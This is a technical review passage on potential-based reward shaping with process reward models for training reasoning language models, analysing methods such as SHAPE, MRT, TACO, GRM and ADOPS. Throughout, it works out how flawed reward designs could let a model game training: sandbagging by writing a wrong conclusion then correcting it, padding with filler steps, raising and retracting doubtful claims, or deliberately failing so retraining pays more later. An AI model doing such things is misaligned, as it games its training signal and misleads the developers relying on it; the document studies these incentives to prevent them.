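In *SHAPE*, Ai and colleagues describe MRT's weight for each segment as R + α(R − Φ), where Φ is the potential before the segment. This matches the pseudocode for MRT's reinforcement-learning version, except that MRT measures the potential at only one random boundary per question. It does not match MRT's definition of progress or its filtering version, which both compare the potentials before and after an episode. Ai and colleagues also state that the intermediate potentials cancel when this weight is summed over a response. They cancel under MRT's definition of progress, but they remain in the sum of R + α(R − Φ) over K segments, which is (1 + α)KR minus α times the sum of all K potentials.

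The team concludes from this formula that MRT invites "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately enters low-potential prefixes to collect a larger bonus when it recovers. But the formula doesn't encourage this, because it gives each segment only its own bonus, which uses the potential as a baseline. Sandbagging would be a real danger if each segment's weight included the bonuses of later segments. Suppose the potential always equals the chance of success, and a detour would lower that chance from 80% to 20%. The detour's bonus, R − 0.8, would average −0.6, while the bonus for answering directly would average zero. The segment after the detour would get +0.8 if the model recovered, but its bonus, R − 0.2, would also average zero, and none of it would go to the detour.

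To test the claim, the team tracked how often the measured potential fell from one boundary to the next during training. The rate fluctuated under MRT, with late spikes, and declined steadily under SHAPE. A method that directly rewards rises in potential should produce fewer falls, so this result doesn't show that MRT-trained models took detours to earn reward. Many of the falls may also be noise. With eight samples and a true success rate that stays at 0.5, the estimate falls at 40% of boundaries by chance. If the true rate stays at 0.9, it falls at 32%, so the rate of falls can change just because the problems become easier for the model.

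### Accuracy and length under SHAPE

The table shows average accuracy and tokens per response across the five benchmarks that Ai and colleagues used. The GRPO and MRT results come from their own runs of those methods.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE | SHAPE's tokens relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 | −32% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 | −30% |
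| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 | −23% |

SHAPE beat GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 points in mathematics and used far fewer tokens. It also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the first model scored 22.3% with SHAPE and 19.1% with GRPO. However, the paper reports no repeated training runs, and two of the five mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points there.

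The length tax cannot account for most of SHAPE's reduction in tokens relative to GRPO. MRT, which has no length tax, used 14% to 24% fewer tokens than GRPO, and SHAPE used only 10% to 11% fewer than MRT. If the team implemented MRT as their formula describes, its potential was only a baseline, and the analysis of the expected update doesn't explain why responses became shorter. MRT was more accurate than GRPO for only one of the three models. The best evidence that the tax shortens responses is that replacing the length-dependent discount with a constant 0.9 raised token use by 13% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 22% on the 2025 AIME.

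SHAPE also reduces the reward for a gain more when the segment starts at a high potential, on the theory that progress from a poor position matters more. In about 410,000 segment transitions from training, the slope relating measured gain to final success was 0.65 for segments that started at a potential of 0.25 or below and 0.55 for those that started at 0.5 or above. Noise in the estimated potentials flattens both slopes, probably by different amounts, because estimates near 0 are less noisy than estimates near 0.5. Part of the difference between the slopes may therefore come from this noise.

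### Sharing samples between attempts

Full continuations avoid the bias of forced answers, but generating them only to measure potentials takes a lot of compute. *Segment Policy Optimization* reduces this waste partly by placing boundaries in short solutions according to the number of low-probability tokens, where the model could easily have continued differently. A stretch of near-certain tokens barely changes the chance of success, so measuring the potential within it would add little information.

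For long solutions, the method builds a tree. The model writes six openings, extends each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways. The 216 outcomes give the potentials for every earlier branch, and training uses the same text that was sampled to estimate them. Each segment's weight is its potential minus the average for the alternatives that share its prefix.

With nine full continuations per boundary, a 1.1B model reached 56.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while GRPO reached 45.7%. Much of that gap came from the method's restriction of updates to low-probability tokens, since adding the same restriction to GRPO raised its accuracy to 53.6%. On 500 competition problems, the tree version led GRPO by 11.6 points with responses of up to 2,000 tokens, 7.6 with up to 4,000, and only 0.8 with up to 32,000, so the main benefit was probably reaching answers in fewer tokens.

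In interactive tasks, separate attempts can arrive at the same situation, so the trainer can compute potentials without extra sampling. *PGPO* groups steps at which the environment displayed identical text and uses the average return from those steps onward as the potential. For example, two failed attempts might reach a closed cabinet, where one opens it and the other only repeats the command to go there. The attempt that opens it can get a better weight because successful attempts passed through the open cabinet. The paper explicitly does not claim policy invariance.

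These potentials are noisy when few attempts visit a state or few succeed. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, training on the differences alone gave 80.3% success, compared with 89.7% for an existing method that compares the final results of different actions in the same situation. Simply adding the two signals gave 87.6%. The combination reached 93.0% only when the trainer reduced the weight on the differences for tasks the model already solved often. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, *PGPO* scored 88.7%, while a competing method scored 90.2%.

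### Probes around a tool call

*TACO* uses only two forced answers, one before the model uses an image-processing tool and one after it has reasoned about the result. The model writes each answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and a checker scores it +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The second score minus the first is +2 if the tool call turns a wrong answer into a right one.

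One experiment compared rewarding the difference between the two scores with rewarding their sum. With the sum, the model could raise its reward by writing its conclusion early, where both probes would detect it. The training reward rose quickly at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference, which cancels out an answer the model already had before the tool call.

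The difference creates an incentive for the sandbagging that Ai and colleagues attributed to MRT. *TACO* applies its weight to the whole response, including the reasoning before the tool call, so the first score is not a baseline. A model that already knows the answer gets a difference of zero if it reasons well from the start, but +2 if it first writes a wrong conclusion and then corrects it after using the tool.

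### Proof checking

A proof checker can locate an error in a formal proof without sampled answers. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, take step rewards from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic gets a score of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. The trainer subtracts the average success rate for that theorem from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO weight, but only on the tactic's first token.

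Kim and Yun interpret this as an approximation to potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the chance of completing the proof and drops to zero after an error. But Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid. A valid tactic can leave a goal that is impossible to prove, and a redundant tactic gets the same score as a useful one. Every tactic after the first error also gets the error score, whereas a true potential difference would penalise the first error once and give later tactics zero. The team tried adding up rewards over later tactics, but training became unstable.

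The method raised the success rate of STP-Lean, a 7B theorem-proving model, from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark, with 64 attempts per theorem. On the ProofNet benchmark, the rate went from 19.1% to 19.0%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they include the effect of the outcome reward. The paper reports that training with tactic scores beat outcome-only training in most settings.

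### Cost compared with a learned PRM

A PRM can score every step in one pass over a response, but someone must first collect labels and train it. Sampling avoids that preparation but adds computation to the training run. Suppose a response of 4,000 tokens has eight equal segments, with seven boundaries between them. Eight full continuations from each boundary add 112,000 tokens, or 28 times the response itself, if they end at the same total length. SHAPE limits each forced answer to 16 tokens, so eight at each boundary add at most 896 tokens. Ai and colleagues found that eight segments used 1.17 times as much training compute as one, and that 16 or 24 segments improved accuracy little further.

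| Source of the potential | What it measures | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned PRM | Predicted correctness or success | One scoring pass per response |
| *Segment Policy Optimization*, short solutions | Success if the model continues | Nine full continuations per boundary |
| *Segment Policy Optimization*, tree | Success if the model continues | Little, since the samples are also training data |
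| MRT, reinforcement learning | Success if the model answers now | Forced answers at one boundary per question |
| SHAPE | Success if the model answers now | Eight short answers per boundary |
| *TACO* | Whether one immediate answer is correct | Two short answers per response |
| *PGPO* | Average return from the same situation | Almost none |
| Lean | Whether the proof is valid so far | Little beyond checking the proof |

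All the measured potentials require a way to check answers, whereas a trained PRM can also score responses to questions with no known answer. When answers can be checked, the extra sampling can be worth the added compute. *Segment Policy Optimization* still outperformed GRPO when both had the same training time. Qu and colleagues expect MRT to perform better at equal total compute too, but did not test this.

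## When the differences do not cancel

Potential differences cancel out of the expected update only if the trainer includes every difference from the question to the end of the response, sets the final potential to zero, uses the same discount throughout, keeps decreases as well as increases, and does not rescale the rewards. If any of these conditions is broken, some of their effect remains in the update, and whether it encourages padding depends on how the condition was broken.

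Suppose a question has a potential of 0.5 and one useful step raises it to 0.8. The model could answer at that point, but it first writes twenty filler steps whose scores alternate between 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows how much the filler adds to the total reward when a correct answer is worth 1.

| How the trainer handles the differences | Reward added by the filler |
|---|---|
| Exact shaping | 0 |
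| Keeps the final score | 0, unless the filler changes that score |
| Leaves out the first difference | 0, unless the filler comes first |
| Discounts by 0.99 inside the differences only | −0.15 |
| The same, with the logarithm of each score as the potential | +0.06 |
| Clips negative differences to zero | +1.0 |
| Rewards only new highs | 0 |
| Subtracts an average difference of −0.05 from every step | +1.0 |

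### A final score that stays in the total

If the finished response keeps its PRM score, the total reward with a weight of α on the differences is

R + α[Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0)].

The term αΦ(s_K) is a learned outcome reward added to the real one. In an example from Grześ, one end state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Entering them yields 100 + 10γ and 1000γ respectively, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Dropping the last difference doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends at Φ(s_{K−1}), which also depends on what the model wrote.

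With scores between 0 and 1 and α below 1, a wrong response can never get a higher reward than a correct one. But the scores can still change which approach to a problem has the higher average reward. If one approach succeeds 60% of the time with an average final score of 0.5, and another succeeds 50% of the time with an average final score of 0.9, the second has the higher average reward for any α above 0.25. Adding steps doesn't increase the reward unless they raise the final score, as a confident closing paragraph might.

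The trainer needs to zero the potential for responses that hit the token limit, as well as for finished ones. If it zeroes the potential only when the model gives an answer, the model can get more reward by running out of tokens than by answering. For example, at a prefix that the PRM scores at 0.8, but from which the model would be right only 60% of the time, answering earns an average of 0.6 and running out of tokens earns 0.8 (with α = 1, and before subtracting Φ(s_0) from both). Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at the time limit in their grid experiments, but their discount of 0.99 over 324 steps shrank it to about 4% of what it would have been without discounting.

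Some methods deliberately keep the final score in the total reward. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long computer tasks, such as repairing a company's sales database. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with a hidden correct version and computes a potential between 0 and 1. The total reward is 1 for passing the task plus 0.25 times the final potential. *TEV* acknowledges that this changes the objective.

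GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. With eight attempts per task, all of them fail 66% of the time if the success rate is 5%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%. Exact shaping would leave those groups tied because the differences would cancel. In one group of eight unsuccessful attempts, two agents submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of context, and one completed the database but never submitted it. Training can use the final potentials to distinguish these attempts.

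This potential is much harder to exploit than a PRM score, because it reaches 1 only when the real checker would accept the files, and each task must give 14 attempts at cheating a score of zero. It can still favour a strategy that passes less often. An agent that passes 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.375 on average, while one that passes 20% of the time and otherwise reaches a potential of 0.9 earns 0.43. Even so, a 27-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the computing and mathematics tasks of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, measured by the share of tasks solved within five attempts. The new training tasks also contributed to this result.

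A learned final score can also measure something the answer check misses. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to prefer coherent reasoning without redundant steps. Using it in reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9%. The model learned only from pairs of correct solutions, which did not directly teach it to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so it can supplement the outcome reward but cannot replace it.

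Setting the final potential to zero can make finishing look bad early in training. To counter this, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) caps the potential at 0.9, where the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Policy invariance doesn't require the cap, but it ensures that the step that reaches the goal earns at least 0.1.

### A missing first difference

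A PRM that scores only steps gives no score to the question alone, so the first difference is easy to leave out. The remaining differences then sum to −Φ(s_1) if the final potential is zero, or to +Φ(s_1) under Delta, which reverses the sign. In both cases, the total depends on the model's first step.

Suppose that restating the question scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, while a useful substitution scores 0.75 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. With equal weights on process and outcome, the average total under Delta is 1.48 for the restatement and 1.35 for the substitution. With ordinary differences, the average totals are −0.48 and −0.15, so the substitution has the higher total. But a nonsensical opening that scores 0.1 and leads to a correct answer 10% of the time has an average total of 0 with ordinary differences, which is higher than either.

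This remainder can distort only one step per response, so it cannot reward unlimited padding. The trainer can easily fix it by assigning the question any fixed potential, including zero, because every response to that question shares it.

### A discount in only one place

The shaping theorem allows a discount factor below 1 if the trainer also discounts the returns by that factor. Language-model trainers usually add up rewards without discounting. If the differences still contain a discount, they sum to

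−Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s_1) + Φ(s_2) + … + Φ(s_{K−1})].

When scores are positive, each extra step adds a penalty. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, the penalty is 0.008 per step. That is small for whole steps, but if the trainer computes a difference for every token, the penalties over 125 tokens add up to the reward for a correct answer.

The penalty applies to useful steps as well as padding, and it rises with the score. Five routine steps incur a total penalty of 0.04 if the model writes them after a breakthrough that raises its score from 0.2 to 0.8, but only 0.01 if it writes them before. The reward therefore favours postponing the breakthrough. SHAPE's deliberate penalty on long segments also rises with the score.

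When the potential is negative, the penalty for each extra step becomes a bonus. If the potential is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer and stays at −2, each extra step adds 0.02 to the reward, and a hundred steps add 2. The bonus grows as the right answer becomes less likely, so the model gains most from stalling when it is doing badly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that adding a constant c to the potential changes the reward for each non-final step by −c(1 − γ), so subtracting 1 from every PRM score would be enough to turn the penalty into a bonus.

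In their three failed runs with a negative potential, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. Reversing the sign made running out of time the worse outcome, but some runs still failed. These agents maximised discounted returns, for which the guarantee still held almost exactly. Training a language model on undiscounted returns would put the bonus directly into the objective.

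### Clipped falls and rewards for new highs

A developer might set negative differences to zero to avoid punishing a model for exploring. The rises then no longer cancel against the falls, and the total becomes

½[Σ|Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1})| + Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0)].

Every fall followed by a recovery adds to this total. A model could repeatedly write a doubtful claim, retract it and collect the reward for the recovery. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested clipping on both their grid tasks, and the agents did not learn in any of the 20 runs. They moved back and forth, collecting 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping rewards per timed-out episode, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when falls counted too. Unlike a grid position, a text prefix never recurs, but the score can still rise and fall in the same way as the text grows.

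Clipping also rewards padding that is not designed to exploit it. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5 and the trainer estimates it from eight continuations at each step, noise in the estimates makes the positive part of each difference average about 0.1. Twenty useless steps therefore earn a total reward of about 2.

An alternative is to pay only when the score exceeds its previous maximum. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with a score ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the known right answer after step k. If h_{k−1} is the highest score before step k, including the score for the question alone, the reward is

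g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_{k−1}).

The next table compares the three rules on the same scores. For simplicity, the total includes the final score. The scores are between 0 and 1 instead of log-probabilities.

| | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Difference | | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clipped difference | | +0.6 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
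| New highs only | | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Rewards for new highs add up to the highest score minus the initial one, so repeating a fall and recovery earns nothing. Noise can still make the total grow with extra steps, but much more slowly than with clipped differences. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.18, the highest of ten scores averages 0.28 above the true level and the highest of a hundred averages 0.45. With the same errors, clipped differences would earn about 10 over a hundred steps.

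The total still isn't policy-invariant, because it depends on the highest score reached during the response and ignores any later decline. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone, which cannot accumulate but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. If the score is the log-probability of the right answer, a model might list many candidate answers, since mentioning the right one could raise its probability and the model would keep the reward even after rejecting that answer.

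The training procedure in *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* adds up each response's gains, normalises the sum within the group and applies the result to every reasoning token. A decisive step and a redundant one in the same response therefore get the same weight, although the paper presents its reward as a way to credit the decisive steps. The initial score is the same for the whole group, so the weight depends only on the highest score each response reached.

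The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the English TAL-SCQ5K questions from 64.0% to 73.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 62.0%. The method also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. Removing this imitation lowered the accuracy of a model trained on MATH from 13.3% to zero on the 2025 AIME, a difference of four problems, and from 61.4% to 60.8% on MATH. The method thus keeps most of its accuracy on MATH without imitation, but the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of rewarding only new highs.

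### Standardised rewards

The process-reward version of GRPO subtracts the average difference from every step, which rewards extra steps when the final potential is zero. If the final score is kept and scores tend to rise, the average is positive, so the subtraction penalizes extra steps. For example, if scores rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten steps, the average difference is 0.04, and each additional step loses 0.04 before rescaling.

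Standardising whole-response totals within a group adds no such reward at each step, but it can greatly enlarge a small remainder. For example, if four failed attempts have final potentials of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the weight is 0.25 as in *TEV*, their rewards are 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.075. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives standardised rewards of −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. Under outcome rewards alone, a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones gets the same values.

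The factor of 0.25 has no effect here because it multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation they are divided by. If padding caused the higher final potential, training would reinforce the padding as strongly as it would the only correct answer in a group. The same kind of division amplified the small prediction rewards that made Wang's agents collapse.

*TACO* gives this normalisation as one reason for not claiming a full guarantee. Its other reason is that the probe only approximates the true value of a state, but that would not affect the shaping theorem.

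### An audit of stored solutions

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) checked whether several process rewards would rank correct solutions first. They used the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The dataset labels each line of reasoning +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and records whether each solution's answer is correct.

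For each question, the team added each solution's outcome reward to its process rewards and found the highest total. A correct solution whose total is below the highest is a false negative, and a wrong solution that reaches the highest total is a false positive. The table gives both as percentages of all solutions. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) are corrections that the team adapted to language models.

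| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total (false negatives) | Wrong, highest total (false positives) | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw labels, 86% of correct solutions did not get the highest total. Many of these may have lost to longer correct solutions rather than to wrong ones, but that still rewards length. About 30% of the solutions with the highest total were wrong. A correct answer was worth 1, and two extra good lines were enough to outweigh it, so the step labels had a large influence.

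Delta almost eliminated the false negatives but produced more false positives than the raw labels. This is partly because Delta's process rewards sum to the first line's label, which is either +1 or −1, so many solutions tie. With raw labels, differences in length usually separate these solutions.

Delta's 13.5% may also overstate how often a wrong solution beat a correct one. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one adds 0, a correct solution with a good first line gets 2 and a wrong solution gets at most 1. A wrong solution can then rank first only if the question has no correct solutions or if they all start with a poor line. Correct solutions that rank below a wrong one would be false negatives, which are rare, so many of the false positives could come from questions with no correct solution in the dataset. The paper does not explain how it counts such questions.

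The audit shows which stored solutions each reward would favour, but the team did not train a model. A model in training could find longer or stranger solutions than any in the dataset. The labels of +1 and −1 also lack the small variations and systematic errors of a PRM's scores. GRM and ADOPS both rank correct solutions first by construction, so their perfect results confirm that the formulas work as designed.

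### Repaying each reward with GRM

The general form of GRM can give the agent any extra reward, but must deduct it later. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two conditions in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Each reward must be deducted exactly once, and not before it is given. For example, a trainer could deduct each reward ten steps after giving it, and deduct any remaining rewards at the end. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that every valid GRM reward is equivalent to some potential-based reward.

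Discounting makes late repayments very large. With γ = 0.99, repaying a reward of 1 after a thousand steps requires a deduction of about 23,000. The language-model version avoids this by using γ = 1. It also drops the condition on timing and subtracts the solution's average label from each step:

new reward for a step = its label − the average label in the solution.

The labels +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1 average 0.6. Subtracting that average gives each good step +0.4 and the poor one −1.6, for a total of zero. Ten more good steps would raise the average to 0.87, but the total would still be zero. Every correct solution therefore has a higher total than every wrong one, regardless of length.

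Dropping the condition on timing creates a problem for policy gradients that use the return-to-go. The average includes later labels, so a new step changes the rewards of earlier ones. As with Delta, the trainer then ignores past rewards that are not really fixed. The process part of the weight on step k is

(k − 1) × (average of all labels − average of labels before step k).

Suppose a model has written one good line and one poor line whose scores average zero. If it finishes with one good line, that line gets a process weight of 0.67. If it writes eight good filler lines before finishing, the first filler line gets 1.64. That is 0.97 more, almost as much as a correct answer is worth, although the process rewards total zero in both cases. Weighting every step by the full total would remove this incentive, but the process rewards would then contribute nothing to the update. The proof that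 GRM preserves the best policies applies to the total, so it does not rule out this problem in the usual update.

### Correcting only harmful rewards with ADOPS

ADOPS changes a process reward only when that reward would alter which actions are best. The original version relies on a critic's estimates of future task rewards and extra rewards. For language models, Forbes and colleagues replace these estimates with the total rewards of completed solutions, which is possible because appending a step is deterministic.

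At a given prefix, let U* be the highest process total that any correct solution collects from there on, or zero if that total is negative. Let U be the process total of the solution under consideration, counting the current step. The correction to the current step's reward is

- min(0, 1 + U* − U − ε) if the answer is wrong,
- max(0, U* − U) if the answer is correct,

where ε is a very small positive number. The 1 in the formula for wrong answers is the reward for a correct answer.

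Suppose U* = 4, so the best correct solution has a total of 5 including the outcome reward. A wrong solution with a process total of 9 gets a correction of −4 − ε, which brings it just below 5. A wrong solution with a process total of 3 gets no correction because it already ranks below the correct one. A correct solution with a process total of 2 gets +2, which brings its total to 5 with the outcome reward. All correct solutions therefore total 5, so a longer one has no advantage over a shorter one.

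Even below this limit, padding can raise the reward of a wrong solution. In the example, adding good lines could raise a wrong solution's process total from 3 to almost 5. The highest-scoring solutions would still be correct, but a model that cannot yet solve the problem could earn more reward by padding, which it could not do under exact shaping.

The training evidence for ADOPS comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare and the agent has to explore extensively. The 2025 study by Forbes and colleagues started from a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. Agents trained with GRM or other earlier corrections did no better than agents trained with the uncorrected bonus, while agents trained with ADOPS did better. The team argues that ADOPS did better because it allows the total extra reward to depend on the agent's actions, which GRM prevents.

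## What a changing process reward model does to the guarantee

The analysis so far has assumed that the PRM stays the same throughout training. Some trainers, such as PRIME, retrain it during the run so that it keeps up with what the policy now writes, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A prefix then no longer has a single score, because each snapshot (one fixed version of the PRM) may score it differently. The prefix's score still cancels if the trainer adds it at one step and subtracts the same number at the next. If the two numbers come from different snapshots, any difference between them remains in the summed reward.

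### Scoring each prefix on arrival

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the shaping theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent reached s and t' the time at which it reached s'. The trainer records each state's potential on arrival and subtracts that recorded number one step later, even if the potential has changed in the meantime.

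With γ = 1, suppose a question scores 0.5, the next two prefixes score 0.8 and 0.6 when the model reaches them, and the final potential is zero. The rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.5. If retraining lowers the 0.8 to 0.7 after the model has moved on, the total stays the same because the trainer still subtracts the original 0.8. Every response still loses only the starting potential, so the best policies don't change. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that the proof omits tasks that end. For those tasks, the final potential must still be zero.

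Earlier work had suggested that an agent's policy could not converge until its potential stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where each step gave a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gave 100. In one version, each square received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the upper limit on the random potential rose with the square's distance from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, agents in both versions learned the shortest route, which was 41 steps, but they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

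### One snapshot for each batch

A language-model trainer usually samples a batch of responses, scores them and then updates the model. If snapshot m scores the whole batch, it is a fixed potential for that batch, and the original theorem applies unchanged. Each response's total reward is R − Φ_m(s_0), and the weight on step k is R − Φ_m(s_{k−1}).

Retraining the process reward model before the next batch changes only the constant for each question. If a question's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, every response to it gains 0.2, padded or not, and their ranking stays the same. Lidayan and colleagues likewise allow a trainer to update the models behind a potential between batches, as long as they stay fixed within each episode.

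A retrained PRM also depends on the policy's own past responses, and the literature is divided on whether the guarantee still holds in that case. Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in the original task does not follow if the potential depends on the learner's internal state, such as its current policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* proves that the guarantee holds even when the potential depends on the entire training history, if whatever remains after the cancellation does not depend on the action the agent is choosing.

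A snapshot fixed before the trainer samples the batch meets this condition, because nothing the model writes in the batch can change Φ_m(s_0). Bahrpeyma's caution applies if one treats the whole run as a single problem. A learner that planned across batches could deliberately fail a question so that retraining lowered the question's starting score, then earn more for solving it later. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives no credit for this, because a response's return excludes rewards from later batches.

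The order of scoring and retraining matters, however. Suppose the trainer fits the PRM to a new batch before scoring that batch. Most later prefixes occur in only one response, so a PRM that memorised the outcomes would score each of them at that response's own R. The weight R − Φ(s_{k−1}) would then be zero, and those steps would contribute nothing to the update. All G responses share the question, so its fitted score would be their average outcome. That average includes the response being judged, which multiplies the expected update for the first step by 1 − 1/G, a reduction of one eighth when G = 8. Because the updates for later steps shrink more, the direction of the whole update can change. Scoring the batch before training the PRM on it avoids the problem.

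### A new snapshot in the middle of a response

The extended theorem becomes important when an agent works for hours on one task and the scorer loads new snapshots while it works. A natural implementation would score both prefixes with the newest snapshot each time. Let Φ_k be the snapshot in use at step k. The reward is then Φ_k(s_k) − Φ_k(s_{k−1}), and the sum over the response, with a final potential of zero, is

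−Φ_1(s_0) + [Φ_1(s_1) − Φ_2(s_1)] + [Φ_2(s_2) − Φ_3(s_2)] + … + [Φ_{K−1}(s_{K−1}) − Φ_K(s_{K−1})].

Each bracket is the old score of a visited prefix minus its new score. If the PRM's scores are falling, the brackets are positive and the model gets more reward by passing through more prefixes. If the scores are rising, each extra step reduces the reward, whether or not the step is useful.

Suppose the question scores 0.5, a useful step raises the score to 0.8, and filler leaves it unchanged under any one snapshot. Before each step after the first, a new snapshot replaces the old one and lowers every score by 0.02. The table compares answering immediately with first writing ten filler steps, leaving out the outcome reward.

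| Scoring rule and response | Useful step | All filler | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest snapshot, no filler | +0.30 | | −0.78 | −0.48 |
| Newest snapshot, ten filler steps | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| Scores on arrival, no filler | +0.30 | | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Scores on arrival, ten filler steps | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Under the newest-snapshot rule, the filler receives no direct reward, but it delays the answer until the PRM has lowered the amount subtracted when the model answers. The gain of 0.20 cannot grow forever, because the general decline in scores must stop at zero.

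Errors that the PRM corrects only after the fact have no such limit. Suppose each new piece of filler scores 0.80 at first, retraining then lowers the score of that prefix to 0.75, and the next piece of filler brings it back to 0.80. Every filler step now receives a reward of 0.05, so twenty of them receive as much as a correct answer. This happens even though the PRM is right to lower its score, because the trainer subtracts the corrected score instead of the one it originally added. The trainer can remove the incentive by recording each score when it first arrives and subtracting that one, or by waiting until the response is finished and scoring all of it with one snapshot of the PRM.

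### Stored responses

Some trainers keep old responses and learn from them again after the PRM has changed. They can keep the old rewards or rescore the whole response with the new snapshot. The rewards telescope either way, summing to R − Φ_old(s_0) if they are kept and R − Φ_new(s_0) if the response is rescored.

Bahrpeyma identifies a third pattern that fails, in which the trainer recomputes the score after each step but uses the stored score from before it. The total is then −Φ_old(s_0) plus the sum of new score minus old score over the intermediate prefixes. This remainder has the opposite sign to the previous one, so a PRM whose scores rise with retraining rewards extra steps. If retraining raises each score by 0.05, a response with twenty intermediate prefixes gains 1 in total reward.

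Müller and Kudenko use rescoring in robotics. Their method periodically retrains a potential on a vision-language model's preferences between images, then recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored transitions. They cite the 2012 theorem to argue that this preserves the best policies. Bahrpeyma objects that if the method refreshes both scores, the original 1999 theorem is the one that applies, to a series of different fixed potentials. The objection is fair, but the best policies are still preserved at each stage, because shaping with each potential leaves them unchanged.

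Stored responses cause a separate problem when GRPO compares them with new ones. Suppose four stored responses and four new ones all fail the same question, whose score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Each stored response then totals −0.5 and each new one −0.3. After the trainer subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, every stored response gets −1 and every new one gets +1, although all eight failed. For the new responses, this shift adds noise but no bias, because it doesn't depend on what they contain. For the stored ones, it also pushes the model away from what it used to write, unless the trainer corrects for their having come from an earlier policy. Rescoring the whole group with one snapshot of the reward model removes the difference.

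### A critic that expects the old scores

If PPO's critic has learned the shaped returns perfectly under the old snapshot, it predicts V(s) − Φ_old(s). Write d(s) for the change in a prefix's score, Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s). Immediately after the PRM changes, the weight on a step before the last is

- V(s_k) − V(s_{k−1}) + d(s_k) − d(s_{k−1}) if λ = 0,
- R − V(s_{k−1}) − d(s_{k−1}) if λ = 1.

At λ = 1, the outdated critic adds only a baseline, which changes the noise in the update. At λ = 0, the update favours steps that lead to prefixes whose scores have risen most.

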